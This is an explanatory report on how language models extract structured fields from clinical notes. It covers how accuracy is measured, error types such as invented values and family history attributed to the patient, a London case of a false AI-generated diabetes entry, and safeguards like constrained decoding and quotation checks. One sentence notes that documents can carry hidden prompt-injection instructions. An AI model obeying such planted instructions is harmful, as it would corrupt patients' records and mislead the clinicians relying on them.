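# Safety and assurance of language models that extract structured data from clinical documents

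## What clinical document extraction does and how its accuracy is measured

Clinical document extraction converts free text about patients into structured data. A clinical document is any text that health workers write in the course of care, such as a hospital's letter to a general practitioner (GP), a radiology or pathology report, a discharge summary, or clinic notes. A field is one item of data to be extracted, such as whether the patient has type 2 diabetes. A schema is the fixed list of fields, with the type and permitted values of each. Hospitals, general practices, disease registries and research groups now use large language models for part of this work. These are programs trained on very large amounts of text that can follow instructions in ordinary language.

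Clinicians write prose because it can hold more than a code (Hess, van Veenendaal and colleagues, 2026, *SIFTING*). But software needs a value in a known field to count patients, send a recall letter or warn about a drug, and much of what clinicians write is never entered in one. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) converted 300,720 discharge summaries into tables. The summaries came from MIMIC, a public database of hospital records used in thousands of research papers. The new tables held ten times as many entries of patient history as the existing coded tables, and medication histories for more than twice as many admissions. They also held discharge medications and physical examination findings, which had no coded counterpart. According to NHS England's *Clinical coding*, every NHS provider in England must record clinical information in SNOMED CT, a standard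 vocabulary that gives each clinical concept its own identifier.

### One note and its correct output

Consider an invented note:

> Father has type 2 diabetes. Took metformin for PCOS until 2021. HbA1c 41 mmol/mol. Chest pain, r/o angina.

PCOS is polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal condition for which doctors sometimes prescribe metformin, a drug better known for diabetes. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average glucose over the past few months, and 48 mmol/mol is the usual threshold for diagnosing diabetes. "R/o" is short for "rule out": the clinician has angina in mind and wants to check for it. With a schema of nine fields, the correct output is this:

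| Field | Correct value | Supporting words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type 2 diabetes (patient) | not documented | none |
| Type 2 diabetes (parent) | present | "Father has type 2 diabetes" |
| Polycystic ovary syndrome | present | "for PCOS" |
| Taking metformin now | absent | "until 2021" |
| Year metformin stopped | 2021 | "until 2021" |
| HbA1c | 41 mmol/mol | "HbA1c 41 mmol/mol" |
| Date of HbA1c test | not documented | none |
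| Chest pain | present | "Chest pain" |
| Angina | uncertain | "r/o angina" |

The patient's own diabetes status is "not documented" rather than "absent" because nobody wrote that she doesn't have it. An HbA1c of 41 makes diabetes unlikely, but that is a reader's inference, and the schema's author has to decide in advance whether inferences count. Metformin is correctly labelled "absent" because the clinician wrote that the patient had stopped taking it.

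Many projects use a coarser set of answers. Chen (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, asked ten yes/no questions about notes from 100 patients of a lung clinic at Stanford. The sample prompt for interstitial lung disease requires "No" both when a clinician has ruled the disease out and when the note doesn't mention it. This may do no harm when deciding whom to enter in a lung disease registry. But if the same "No" were copied into a patient's record, the next doctor would believe that someone had checked for the disease. Hess and colleagues, who extract tumour findings from radiology reports, mark each finding positive, possible or negative. Only positive findings count towards the tumour stage, but the software highlights possible ones in the report so that a clinician can check them.

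### Abstractors and hand-written rules

Before language models, people did most of this work, and in many places they still do. Trained staff called abstractors read records and fill in fields by hand. *Scanning and Coding* (West and Brazier, 2022) sets out the routine for an NHS unit that processes letters for general practices. Staff scan each letter, read it on the day it arrives and sort it by urgency. They match the name, date of birth, address and NHS number to the right record, then code any new diagnosis, newly started drug, procedure or measurement such as blood pressure. When they are unsure of a code, they ask the GP. Manual abstraction is slow, and in cancer registries it contributes to delays of up to 24 months after a diagnosis (Simkin, Rizvi and colleagues, 2026, *Adapting Natural Language Processing Models Across Jurisdictions*).

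Programmers tried to speed up extraction with rules. Tools such as MetaMap and cTAKES picked out medical terms, and further rules determined how the surrounding sentence affected each term's meaning. *ContextD*, a study of Dutch clinical text, describes a widely used set of these rules, ConText. By default, the algorithm treats a condition as real, recent and the patient's own, then searches the sentence for trigger phrases that override one of those defaults. "No signs of" before "viral infection" negates it, and so does "is ruled out" after it. A trigger's scope extends to the edge of the sentence unless a terminating phrase ends it sooner.

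On the invented note, a rule with "father" as a trigger would handle the first sentence correctly. In the last sentence, the rules would turn an open question into a denial if the author of the trigger list had grouped "r/o" with "ruled out". Rules also fail in ways their authors do not foresee. *Evaluation of Doc'EDS*, a test of a French hospital search tool with patterns for negation, family history and hypotheses, reports that the software tagged a prealbumin result of 0.16 as negated. *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues, 2026) attributes the limits of the older tools to varied phrasing, missing context and the volume of irrelevant text. Language models handle wording that nobody listed in advance far better.

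### From document to record

A present-day pipeline still uses rules and people, with a language model between them. It first converts the document to text, unless the document is a typed note, which is text already. A scanned letter has to go through optical character recognition, software that converts the image of a page into characters. If the software misreads a digit, the wrong digit looks like any other in the text passed to the next step.

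Long documents then need to be divided. Schwethelm and colleagues split each discharge summary into its sections and used the simplest method that worked for each. They extracted sex and discharge destination with rules alone, and medications, past history and examination findings with a language model. For allergies and diagnoses, they applied rules first and used the model only when the result failed a check. They left three narrative sections as prose because converting them to tables would have lost information.

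For the sections that need a model, the software sends the model the text, instructions and the schema. *Who Fails Where?* (2026) describes a pipeline for ultrasound reports on endometriosis that puts the schema in the prompt as JSON, a plain-text format of named fields and values. The model then returns a JSON object, which for the invented note would contain nine field names, each with a value.

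Writing the instructions is hard. Sivaraman and colleagues spent eight months with seven cancer research teams, who defined fourteen extraction tasks. The clinicians ran into obstacles in twelve of them. One team wanted to know whether a patient's cancer had come back, which required combining pathology and radiology notes. The model returned many conflicting extractions for the same patient, and the team had not solved this problem by the end of the study.

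Schwethelm and colleagues' software automatically restricts the model to outputs that fit the schema, then validates the result and retries if validation fails. This guarantees only the format of the answer, so the output "type 2 diabetes: present" would be well-formed for the invented note whether or not it was correct. Clean-up steps can also introduce errors. The endometriosis pipeline converts zeros, "NA" and empty strings into a single missing-data marker, which would be a mistake in any field where zero is a real answer, such as the number of previous pregnancies.

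Human reviewers can either correct the output or measure its accuracy. In the endometriosis pipeline, a reviewer can jump from a field to the matching passage of the PDF and fix the value before export. Schwethelm and colleagues had three doctors check a sample of at least 171 cases for each section that involved a model, to estimate the number of errors, and left the errors they found uncorrected. After review, the values go into the patient's record or the dataset. Processing all 300,720 summaries cost €1,894.61, or about 0.6 cents each, so reviewers are by far the most expensive component, which creates an incentive to use fewer of them.

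### Counting right and wrong fields

Suppose a batch of notes has 100 fields between them, and abstractors have agreed on the right answers. Those answers are the reference standard. For 50 fields the notes supply a value, with "absent" and "uncertain" counting as values because somebody wrote them down. The other 50 are "not documented". The system does this:

| Result | Fields |
| --- | --- |
| Correct value extracted | 42 |
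| Wrong value extracted in place of a documented one | 2 |
| Value extracted where the notes have none | 4 |
| Documented value missed | 6 |
| Correctly marked "not documented" | 46 |

Precision is the share of extracted values that are correct: 42 of 48, or 87.5%. Recall is the share of documented values that the system extracted: 42 of 50, or 84%. The two wrong values in the second row lower both figures. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two,

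F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which comes to 85.7% here. Plain accuracy, the share of all fields that are right, is 88%, and it is easy to inflate. Add another 100 fields that no note ever mentions and that the system correctly marks "not documented", and accuracy rises to 94% while precision and recall stay where they were.

When a system can accept some fields by itself and send others to a person, which is called escalation, two more measures apply. Coverage is the share of fields accepted without human review, and selective risk is the error rate among those accepted fields. If the system accepts 80 of the 100 fields, and 4 of its 12 errors are among those 80, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 4 in 80, or 5%. Neither figure means much alone, since a system can bring its selective risk close to zero by escalating almost everything.

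Published studies often report either coverage, the share of cases a system resolves without human review, or the error rate among those cases, but not both. Rosenthal (2025) describes MSK-MATCH, a system that screens patients for breast cancer trials. Its coverage was 61.9%, with the other 38.1% of cases sent to people. The reported accuracy of 98.6% covers the whole workflow, including human decisions, so the error rate among the automatically resolved cases is unknown.

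### What a false value and a missed value cost

F1 treats precision and recall as equally important. Hardly anyone who uses extracted data would agree.

A cancer registry, which exists to count every case in a population, is the clearest example. A report flagged by mistake costs a member of staff some reading time, while a missed report can leave a cancer uncounted. Hands, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification*, trained a classifier (a neural network of an older kind than today's language models) to find reportable cancers among pathology reports sent to the Kentucky registry. They compared three weightings of the training penalty on 418,166 reports:

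| Weighting | F1 | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.971 | 0.965 | 0.976 |
| 15 to 1 | 0.922 | 0.858 | 0.997 |
| 30 to 1 | 0.901 | 0.821 | 0.998 |

They chose the middle row over the one with the best F1. By their published error rates, that choice cut missed reports from about 3,700 to about 460 but raised false alarms from about 5,500 to about 25,600, or roughly six extra reports to read for each additional one caught. Simkin and colleagues made a similar trade-off in Newfoundland and Labrador by running two models and flagging a report as cancer if either model did. Together the models missed 24 cancers, compared with 48 and 54 individually, but precision was slightly lower.

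Trial screening is partly similar. If software wrongly suggests a trial, staff find out when they check the patient's eligibility. If it misses one, the patient may never hear of it, and routine practice already misses many. In a six-month evaluation at a working tumour board, where specialists discuss cancer patients' treatment, *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026) found that the software had added 69% of the trial recommendations clinicians finally chose. For exclusion criteria, however, a false finding does more harm than a missed one. If a trial excludes people with diabetes and the software mistakenly attributes a father's diabetes to the patient, she drops off the list and nobody has a reason to look at her again. One way to avoid this is to add a third category. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* describes a system, so far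 tested on synthetic cases, that labels such patients ambiguous and emails the investigator for the missing fact.

In general practice, both kinds of error can affect the patient's care. Under West and Brazier's procedure, staff who code a new diagnosis also add it to the patient's problem list, where every later clinician will see it, so a false diagnosis may affect care for years. A missed diagnosis can mean that nobody follows up what the hospital found. According to suppliers' own figures in NHS England's *AI in General Practice* (2025), 197 practices in South East England were using software to file and code letters in mid-2025. The region had roughly 650 practices. At least some practices have a person check every item. Chiddingfold Surgery's *Clinical Letter Processing With AI* (2026), for example, tells patients that trained staff review each code the system suggests.

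American hospitals report the quality of their sepsis care through SEP-1, a 63-step measure that now affects their Medicare payments. In *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, Boussina, Allison and colleagues (2026) used a language model to fill in the measure at discharge. The usual process samples 20 cases a month and reports them about four months later. One step requires a large volume of intravenous fluid unless the doctor has documented a reason to give less, such as heart failure. If the model misses that reason, a properly treated patient counts as a failure, and in this trial the doctor would get an email about it. A false exemption makes the hospital's care look better than it was. Three experts reviewed every case in the trial.

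In a research dataset, a single wrong field seldom matters because the analysis covers thousands of patients. Systematic errors do more damage. If the software regularly records a parent's diabetes as the patient's own, a study will overstate how common diabetes is, especially among patients with a family history of it, and may find false links between diabetes and other inherited conditions. A larger sample only makes the false result look more precise. Because the dataset isn't used to treat patients, they also have no clinic visit at which to correct the mistake.

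## How extraction errors arise and reach patients

A healthy man in his mid-twenties in London received a letter inviting him to diabetic eye screening, though he had never had diabetes. The invitation appears to have come from a false entry in his GP record. AI software had written the entry, and a member of staff had noticed the error but then saved it by accident. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes the case in enough detail to follow the error past each safeguard.

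### The London case

The man had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis. Around that time, a new entry appeared in his GP record, marked as a summary "generated by Annie AI". Annie is part of a system that Anima Health sells to GP practices for managing incoming letters. The entry described a patient with chest pain and shortness of breath, probably from angina, who had been diagnosed with type 2 diabetes late the previous year. It listed drugs and doses but did not mention tonsillitis. It gave the sender as "Health Hospital" at 456 Care Road, "Health City", with an invented postcode. Nolan reviewed several of the man's other medical records, and they contradicted the entry.

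Anima did not answer Nolan's questions, so the origin of this text is unknown. The address, in "Health City", looks like a placeholder from a sample letter. Perhaps the software received a blank or unreadable document and the model wrote a typical hospital letter instead, as models sometimes do when a note is almost empty. Or the model may have copied a sample letter that developers had put in its instructions. A misreading seems less likely, because a real letter about tonsillitis is unlikely to have had that address.

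The first safeguard was human review, which failed even though the reviewer noticed the error, the part people usually find hard. Dr Matthew Noble, speaking for the NHS, told Nolan that a medical summariser (a member of staff who condenses letters for the record) had spotted the mistake and begun correcting it, but was then distracted and "inadvertently saved the original version".

The software's design affects how much harm such a slip can do. According to Anima's *Coding*, an undated help page that may not match the version in use at the time, Annie automatically applies codes to each document, but they don't enter the patient's record until a user saves it. If the user saves without changing anything, all of Annie's codes go in, and staff can then correct them only in the practice's main record system. If the software instead left out every code that a person hadn't individually confirmed,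 a distracted summariser would save the letter with no codes. That would also be an error, and could be a serious one for a patient with a real new diagnosis, but it would not have added a false diagnosis of diabetes to this man's record.

Under the government guidance *Diabetic eye screening*, a national system automatically extracts the details of patients with diabetes codes from GP records every month and sends them to local screening services, which must use the extract as their main list of whom to invite. Nolan presumes that the man was invited because of the false entry, and this is how that would ordinarily happen. The services check the list each month and must contact the practice about anyone who has disappeared from the extract, for example because the practice removed a code entered in error. But the guidance describes no equivalent check on whether newly listed patients have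 diabetes. The programme exists to prevent blindness, so its checks focus on people it might miss, and under the guidance, services should send an invitation when they are in doubt.

The man worried briefly, then decided the letter must be an administrative mistake. He already had a routine blood test booked for the next day. The nurse there questioned the diagnosis, he said he wasn't diabetic, and they looked through his record together. He later requested the full record and found the entry. Without that appointment, the error might have lasted much longer. It would also have been less obvious in an older patient who already had several diagnoses and took several drugs.

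#### Human error or software error

Noble called the incident a "one-off case of human error". He described the practice's use of AI as limited and supervised, and said Anima "only suggests codes and a summary to a human reviewer". Another NHS worker, whom Nolan does not name, replied that human mistakes are "fairly inevitable" when an AI system produces "completely inaccurate summaries". The worker added that many elderly or less literate patients might never know anything was wrong.

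Both accounts fit the facts, but they disagree about which part of the process to hold responsible. The summariser did make a mistake, but it would have done little harm if the draft had been accurate. Anyone who processes letters all day will sometimes save the wrong version, so a system that depends on this never happening isn't safe. Noble's word "suggests" is also hard to reconcile with Anima's help page, where the codes go into the record unless somebody removes them.

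The description "one-off" is even harder to assess. This entry came to light because a diabetes code triggers a posted invitation to eye screening. A false entry of angina alone would not have triggered one, and might have stayed in the record until a clinician acted on it. Counting such entries would require comparing a sample of filed letters with the codes extracted from them, and Noble cited no such audit.

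The staff who review Annie's output are often not clinicians, although its registration as a low-risk medical device assumes that a clinician will do this. In a customer interview published by Anima (2025), the lead coder at a practice with about 8,000 patients estimated that the software had raised coders' output by about 50%, enough for two coders to handle every document. The practice was also training receptionists to process simpler documents, such as letters from emergency departments. If the London letter reported an emergency visit for tonsillitis, it would have been one of these simpler documents.

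### Kinds of error

The London entry was false from top to bottom. Most extraction errors are smaller and start from words that are really in the document. The invented note from the previous section (father with type 2 diabetes, metformin for PCOS until 2021, HbA1c of 41 mmol/mol, chest pain, "r/o angina") is only four sentences long, but it leaves room for most of them:

| Kind of error | Wrong output | What the note supports |
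| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented value | Date of HbA1c test: 3 March | no date given |
| Family history read as the patient's | Type 2 diabetes (patient): present | father only |
| Open question read as a diagnosis | Angina: present | uncertain |
| Past treatment read as current | Taking metformin now: present | stopped in 2021 |
| Date attached to the wrong event | Date of HbA1c test: 2021 | 2021 is when metformin stopped |
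| Wrong unit | HbA1c: 41% | 41 mmol/mol, about 5.9% |
| Wrong code | PCOS coded as a single ovarian cyst | polycystic ovary syndrome |
| Omission | Chest pain: not documented | present |

A language model can invent values that are not in the document. It generates its answer piece by piece, choosing what is likely to come next given the document and its training. Unless developers add a separate step, nothing forces the answer to come from the document. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes this problem in a nursing system used in several Taiwanese hospitals, where a model organised patients' vital signs for shift handovers. The model sometimes produced an average body temperature that appeared nowhere in the source record. The developers rewrote the instructions to forbid new values and required a nurse to confirm every handover note.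 They still judged the remaining risk unacceptable, so they removed the model from that step and displayed the vital signs directly, which was possible because the measurements were already in the system. Developers cannot bypass the model in this way when a value exists only in prose.

An invented reason can be harder to spot than an invented number. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated GP records, one AI summary stated that a patient's diabetes medication had gone up because of worsening control, which is the usual reason. In this record, the metformin dose had gone up because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and the repeat HbA1c test hadn't been done yet. A "reason for change" field would have held a plausible but false answer, and a later reader might have concluded that the patient's diabetes was getting worse.

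**Errors of context.** The older rule-based tools assumed by default that a condition was real, recent and the patient's own. Language models can go wrong on the same three points. In the invented note, "type 2 diabetes", "metformin" and "HbA1c" appear close together, as they often do in the notes of people who have diabetes. Only "Father" and "for PCOS" indicate that this patient does not have it. A model that gives those words too little weight will record a diagnosis of diabetes, which fits the rest of the note. Models can also misread "r/o angina", as the older rules could.

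**Copied-forward text.** Clinicians often start a new note by pasting in the last one. If tests rule out angina in May but the phrase "r/o angina" stays in the notes until December, a model that reads the December note correctly will still mark angina as uncertain. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a related weakness. In a study that put more than a million prompts to nine language models, the models could repeat false medical claims that appeared in realistic hospital notes. This is a failure of judgement in a chatbot, but an extraction system is supposed to repeat the document, so checking its output against that document would not reveal the mistake. Someone would have to compare the note with the test result.

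**Dates and units.** A model can copy a date correctly but attach it to the wrong event. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, fifteen surgeons made 150 comparisons of hospital-stay summaries and gave 35 low scores for correctness. The paper describes 26 of these as coming from cases "initially interpreted" as errors in the post-operative day, which leaves it unclear how many were real errors. Some unit errors are easier to detect than others. An HbA1c of 41% is impossible, so a simple rule can reject it. A weight of 150 pounds recorded as 150 kilograms is possible, and would more than double any drug dose calculated from body weight.

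Models can record the wrong code or category when they have to interpret the text and then choose from a list of similar entries. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, a study of stroke-treatment reports, found such errors in reports of mechanical thrombectomy, a procedure to pull a clot out of a brain artery. About 45% of the models' false statements gave the wrong side for the vessel, and another 31% gave the wrong name for the reopened vessel. The researchers suggest that models combine these terms incorrectly because the reports repeat "left", "right" and similar vessel names so often. One model also recorded a successful procedure as unsuccessful. These were small models, and stronger ones would probably make fewer such errors, but the errors would look the same.

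Omissions are harder for a reviewer to catch than false values, which are visible on the screen, because finding them means reading the source and noticing what was left out. In a small study of AI summaries in *CARE* (2026), three clinicians working without assistance found 70%, 63% and 20% of the omissions. Omissions are also common. *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* reports that when breast surgeons tried GPT-4o on patient records that arrived as PDFs, they found the summary insufficiently thorough in 45% of cases and had to correct errors in 40%. In a schema, an omission appears as "not documented", which is also the correct answer for many fields.

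All of these errors can happen by accident, but a document can also contain hidden instructions meant to change the model's output, which is known as prompt injection. An NHS requirement quoted by Anima (2025) lists prompt injection as unsafe functionality.

### Well-formed but false

Every wrong output in the table above except the HbA1c percentage could pass a format check, because such a check compares the output with the schema, not with the note. For the stroke reports, for example, it would accept either "left" or "right" as the side. Forcing a model to choose from a list prevents spelling mistakes and stray remarks, but it also gives wrong answers the same format as right ones.

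The endometriosis study introduced earlier, *Who Fails Where?* (January 2026), gives some measurements of where such errors concentrate. Three models filled in 185 fields for each of 49 ultrasound reports from one specialist clinic in Canada. All three were small enough to run on a personal computer with a single graphics card, so no report had to leave the premises. An expert sonographer's double-checked answers served as the reference standard. The best model, gpt-oss:20b, got 86.0% of fields right on average, and the other two got 80.5% and 78.9%. A clinical research assistant doing the same work by hand got 98.4%. The best model therefore got about 26 fields wrong per report, and the research assistant about 3.

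The best model's accuracy depended heavily on the type of field:

| Type of field | Number of fields | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date | 2 | 97.3% |
| Numeric | 6 | 92.7% |
| Text | 19 | 80.0% |
| Categorical | 157 | 77.3% |

These figures are inconsistent with the overall result of 86%. Most fields in the schema are categorical, and the average of the four rows, weighted by number of fields, is only about 78%. The listed fields also total 184 instead of 185. The paper does not explain the difference, so the order of the rows is more reliable than the exact percentages. The top row in particular is based on two fields in 49 reports, or at most 98 values.

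The model was weakest in text and categorical fields, where format checks help least. Its mistakes there came from missing information, misreading negation, and matching clinical terms to the wrong category. For example, a model that misses the "no" in "no nodule seen" returns "present", which is a valid value and passes a format check. Many of the model's mistakes with dates and numbers were mechanical, such as an incomplete measurement or the wrong format, and software can often detect these with simple rules.

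The research assistant made different errors, which rarely came from misunderstanding the report. In a typical error, the assistant read a three-dimensional nodule measurement correctly but did not split it across the three fields the schema required. One such slip can make three fields wrong, which is as many as the assistant got wrong in an average report. The researchers therefore propose automatic validation for dates and numbers and human review for fields that need interpretation.

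The scoring method could have raised or lowered the model's scores. Text and categorical answers had to match the reference exactly after minor clean-up, so a correct synonym counted as wrong. But a field counted as correct when both the model and the reference marked it as not mentioned in the report, which is likely to be the case for many of the 185 fields. The sample is also small, and far more capable models were available by late 2026. The study is therefore better evidence about which fields are difficult than about how many errors a hospital should expect today.

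On a few reports, gpt-oss:20b's accuracy fell below 65%, far below its average, leaving more than 64 wrong fields in a single document. The researchers traced these cases to unusual formatting, which caused a series of errors, and to reports full of negated or conditional findings. A reviewer used to correcting the occasional field may not expect a report in which more than a third of the answers are wrong. Mean accuracy was 88.8% when the prompt named the seven most clinically important fields and 87.0% with the general prompt, a small difference compared with the variation between reports.

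### When the software reads only part of the record

An ultrasound report fits in a single request to a model, but a hospital patient's full record may contain hundreds of notes, and a person or program has to select which ones the model receives. A fact that appears only in an unselected note will be missing from the extracted data, however accurate the model is.

An August 2026 preprint by Bodanki and colleagues examined this in Epic IP Insights, a tool that summarises patients' charts inside the electronic health record (EHR). According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), which summarises the preprint, the researchers collected 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters across seven hospitals. On average, the tool had used 5.8% of the available notes.

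The 5.8% figure does not show how much important information the summaries missed. Hospital notes repeat each other a great deal, so a good selection could leave most of them out and still include the important facts. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an earlier version of Epic's tool at UC San Diego Health, which drew only on discharge summaries and doctors' notes from emergency departments and outpatient clinics. Input and output together could not exceed 8,192 tokens (the units of text a model processes), or roughly 6,000 English words. An allergy recorded only by a ward nurse would not reach the model.

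Bodanki and colleagues also built an automated detector for false statements, which split each summary into individual facts and checked them. They developed it on 30 summaries, then compared it with physicians' judgements on five more. The detector and the physicians agreed on all but nine of the 295 facts (96.95%). When run on the remaining 671 summaries, the detector flagged 11.79% of 40,452 facts, or about seven of the sixty facts in an average summary.

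Yesil Science's conclusion that nearly one in eight facts was fabricated goes further than the evidence allows. If the detector is wrong about 3% of the time, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 15%, and the 3% estimate is based on only five summaries. Even 9% would be high. In the same evaluation, 45.9% of the clinicians surveyed felt comfortable relying on the output with little verification. That share is worrying if each summary contains several unsupported facts, although Yesil Science treats it as a sign of scepticism because more than half were not comfortable.

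The tool also gave different answers to the same request. When it regenerated summaries, only 37.9% of 385 pairs had the same meaning. Two different summaries can both be accurate if they include different facts, but two different values for a structured field are less likely to both be accurate. For example, if a model processes the same document twice and returns different values for "year metformin stopped", at least one is wrong.

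### Error rates per fact and per document

Other studies report much lower rates of invented content, partly because they count different things. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari and colleagues, 2025), clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences in AI-generated clinical notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports the resulting rates as 1.47% for invented content and 3.45% for omissions. In contrast, *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams and colleagues, 2025) found that 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits contained invented content and 47% omitted relevant information.

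The two results are closer than they look, because the first is a rate per sentence and the second a rate per document. If each sentence has an independent 1.47% chance of containing something invented, the chance that a note of 30 sentences contains at least one invention is

1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 36%.

A system that extracts 100 fields per patient and gets 99% of fields right will get all 100 right for only about 37% of patients if its errors are independent. In practice, errors cluster in difficult documents, as they did in the endometriosis reports, so more patients would have error-free records and a few would have records with many errors.

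Most of these errors would not injure anyone. In Williams and colleagues' study, which used older models, reviewers scored potential harm on a scale up to 7. The average score was 0.57, and only three errors scored 4 or higher, where 4 meant possible permanent harm. Clinicians in Asgari and colleagues' study judged the fabrications they found to be more serious, with 44% able to affect a patient's diagnosis or management if uncorrected.

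## Schemas, source quotations and rule checks

Ordinary computer programs require the least computation of any safeguard against extraction errors. They run in a fraction of a second and give the same result every time. They check format, exact wording and arithmetic, but do not interpret the note's meaning.

### Constrained decoding

Each time a language model adds a token to its answer, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one. Constrained decoding adds a filter before the pick. The software works out which tokens the schema allows next, sets the probability of all others to zero, and scales up the rest so that they sum to one. In the notation of Hess and colleagues, slightly simplified, a permitted token x gets the probability

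P_C(x) = P(x) / Z,

where P(x) is the model's original probability for x and Z is the total original probability of all permitted tokens.

For the angina field of the invented note, suppose each answer is a single token and the model gives "possible" a probability of 0.5, "uncertain" 0.4 and "present" 0.1. The schema doesn't allow "possible", so Z is 0.5 and the probability of "uncertain" rises to 0.8. In this example, the filter replaces "possible", a reasonable answer in the wrong words, with the correct value, "uncertain".

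OpenAI's developer guide *Structured outputs* promises that the model will not omit a required field or return a value outside the permitted list. The exceptions are when the model refuses a request for safety reasons or reaches the length limit before finishing its answer. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* makes a similar guarantee for field types and required fields. According to Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models*, the schema cannot restrict the size of a number, so a separate program has to reject an impossible weight afterwards.

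These guarantees cover only the form of the answer. *MasonNLP at MEDIQA-SYNUR 2026* (Karim and Uzuner, 2026) describes a system that extracted nurses' observations from synthetic conversations with patients, using a schema of 193 concepts. Its code discarded any concept outside the schema and restricted multiple-choice answers to the permitted values. The best version still had a precision of 78.6% and a recall of 82.2%.

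### Fields without a "not documented" option

Constrained decoding can also create errors. Suppose the model's probabilities for the patient's own diabetes status are 0.90 for "not documented", 0.07 for "present" and 0.03 for "absent". If the schema permits only "present" and "absent", their probabilities total 0.10, and renormalizing raises "present" from 7% to 70%. The output is then "present", with no sign that "not documented" was the most probable answer. Requiring a date for the HbA1c test also forces an answer. The model has to write a date, and the only one in the note is 2021, when the patient stopped taking metformin.

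*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured how often models invent answers by giving thirteen of them questions that the input could not answer. In one test, the input was a social media post with 870 replies but no reply text, and the question was how people had reacted. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2% of trials when it could answer in prose and in all 40 trials when a schema required one. When the schema also permitted "insufficient evidence", it never invented one.

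The option helped much less with the nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They still invented a reaction in 60% to 100% of trials. Usman also ran five of them under constrained decoding that always permitted "insufficient evidence", and none used it in any of the three fields that mattered. The nine models had already invented reactions in 65% to 100% of trials when answering in prose, so the schema was not the main cause. The models were small and the inputs were not clinical, so these rates may not apply in a hospital. But a developer should test whether a model uses the "not documented" option when the notes don't contain the information for a field.

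Some developers ask models to invent missing values. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extraction from images, prompts the model to fill a missing required field with a default or, for a fixed list, the first permitted value. If a clinical schema listed "present" first for a required diagnosis field, a model following this instruction would record the diagnosis as present whenever the note didn't mention it.

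The "not documented" option also needs a definition. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, asked a model to fill in 17 fields with "yes", "no" or "not documented", using three wordings of the same instructions on 6,500 discharge summaries. The results disagreed 24,523 times. In 68.6% of those disagreements, one wording produced "no" and another "not documented", while only 1.9% were between "yes" and "no". Murin had no human reference standard, so the study cannot show which wording produced the right answers. The disagreement is understandable because "lungs clear", for example, could mean that pneumonia is absent or that nobody has commented on it. Unless the instructions specify how to classify such cases, the model will classify them inconsistently.

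### Whether strict formats lower accuracy

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) addresses developers' worry that forcing a format makes models less accurate. It proves that the filter alone cannot do this if the prompt and the model's prior reasoning stay the same and the schema permits the correct answer. Under these conditions, the filter divides that answer's probability by numbers no greater than one, so the probability can only rise or stay the same. The proof does not apply when the schema excludes the correct answer, as in the diabetes example.

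In practice the prompt usually changes too. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic problems. Asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 points for the constraint itself. Most recent closed models lost almost no accuracy. Letting a model reason in prose before formatting its answer recovered most of the loss. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes more of the loss to the constraint, which lowered accuracy by 1.2, 4.4 and 25.3 points in three open models. The largest loss was in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024.

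Extraction usually requires less reasoning than a mathematics problem, and the one clinical comparison found that constraints had little effect on most models. In *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026), a study of finding and labelling medical terms in text, constraints changed the F1 of seven models by between −0.014 and +0.008. Two other models, which write out their reasoning before answering, did much worse when the constraint also covered the reasoning, and one of them found no correct terms. Both recovered when the constraint applied only to the final answer, although they were also allowed longer outputs. Constraints may cause more problems with large schemas. *ExtractBench* (2026) reports that vendors' constrained modes reject some schemas and can lower accuracy on complex ones.

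For a short schema and a recent model, then, the constraint probably reduces accuracy only slightly, as long as the model can reason before the constraint begins. A hospital running a small model on its own computers has more reason to measure accuracy with and without the constraint, but it may need the constraint regardless. *Lot Machine* (2026) extracted data from auction catalogues and found that small local models never produced valid JSON without it.

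### Source quotation

A program can also check an answer against the document, which developers call grounding. The model returns the words that support each value, and the program searches the document for them. The quotation has to be exact because a search cannot confirm a paraphrase. Hess and colleagues make false quotations impossible by using constrained decoding to allow only tokens that continue some passage of the report.

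This check might well have caught the false entry in London. If the hospital's letter was about tonsillitis, or was blank, a search for "angina" would have found nothing. But the search must cover only the document. The model may have copied a sample letter from its instructions, and if so, a search that included the instructions would have found every word.

The check proves that a passage exists, which is much weaker than proving that it supports the value. On the invented note, it gives these results:

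| Model's output | Quotation | Found in the note? | Value correct? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date of HbA1c test: 3 March | "HbA1c on 3 March" | no | no |
| Type 2 diabetes (patient): present | "type 2 diabetes" | yes | no |
| Taking metformin now: present | "Took metformin" | yes | no |
| Polycystic ovary syndrome: present | "for PCOS" | yes | yes |

The quotation in the second row is real, but it refers to the father's diabetes. Hess and colleagues' system, which determined lung tumour stage with 90% accuracy, made similar errors even though every finding was linked to real text. In six of its twelve errors, it chose a different nodule as the main tumour than the specialists did.

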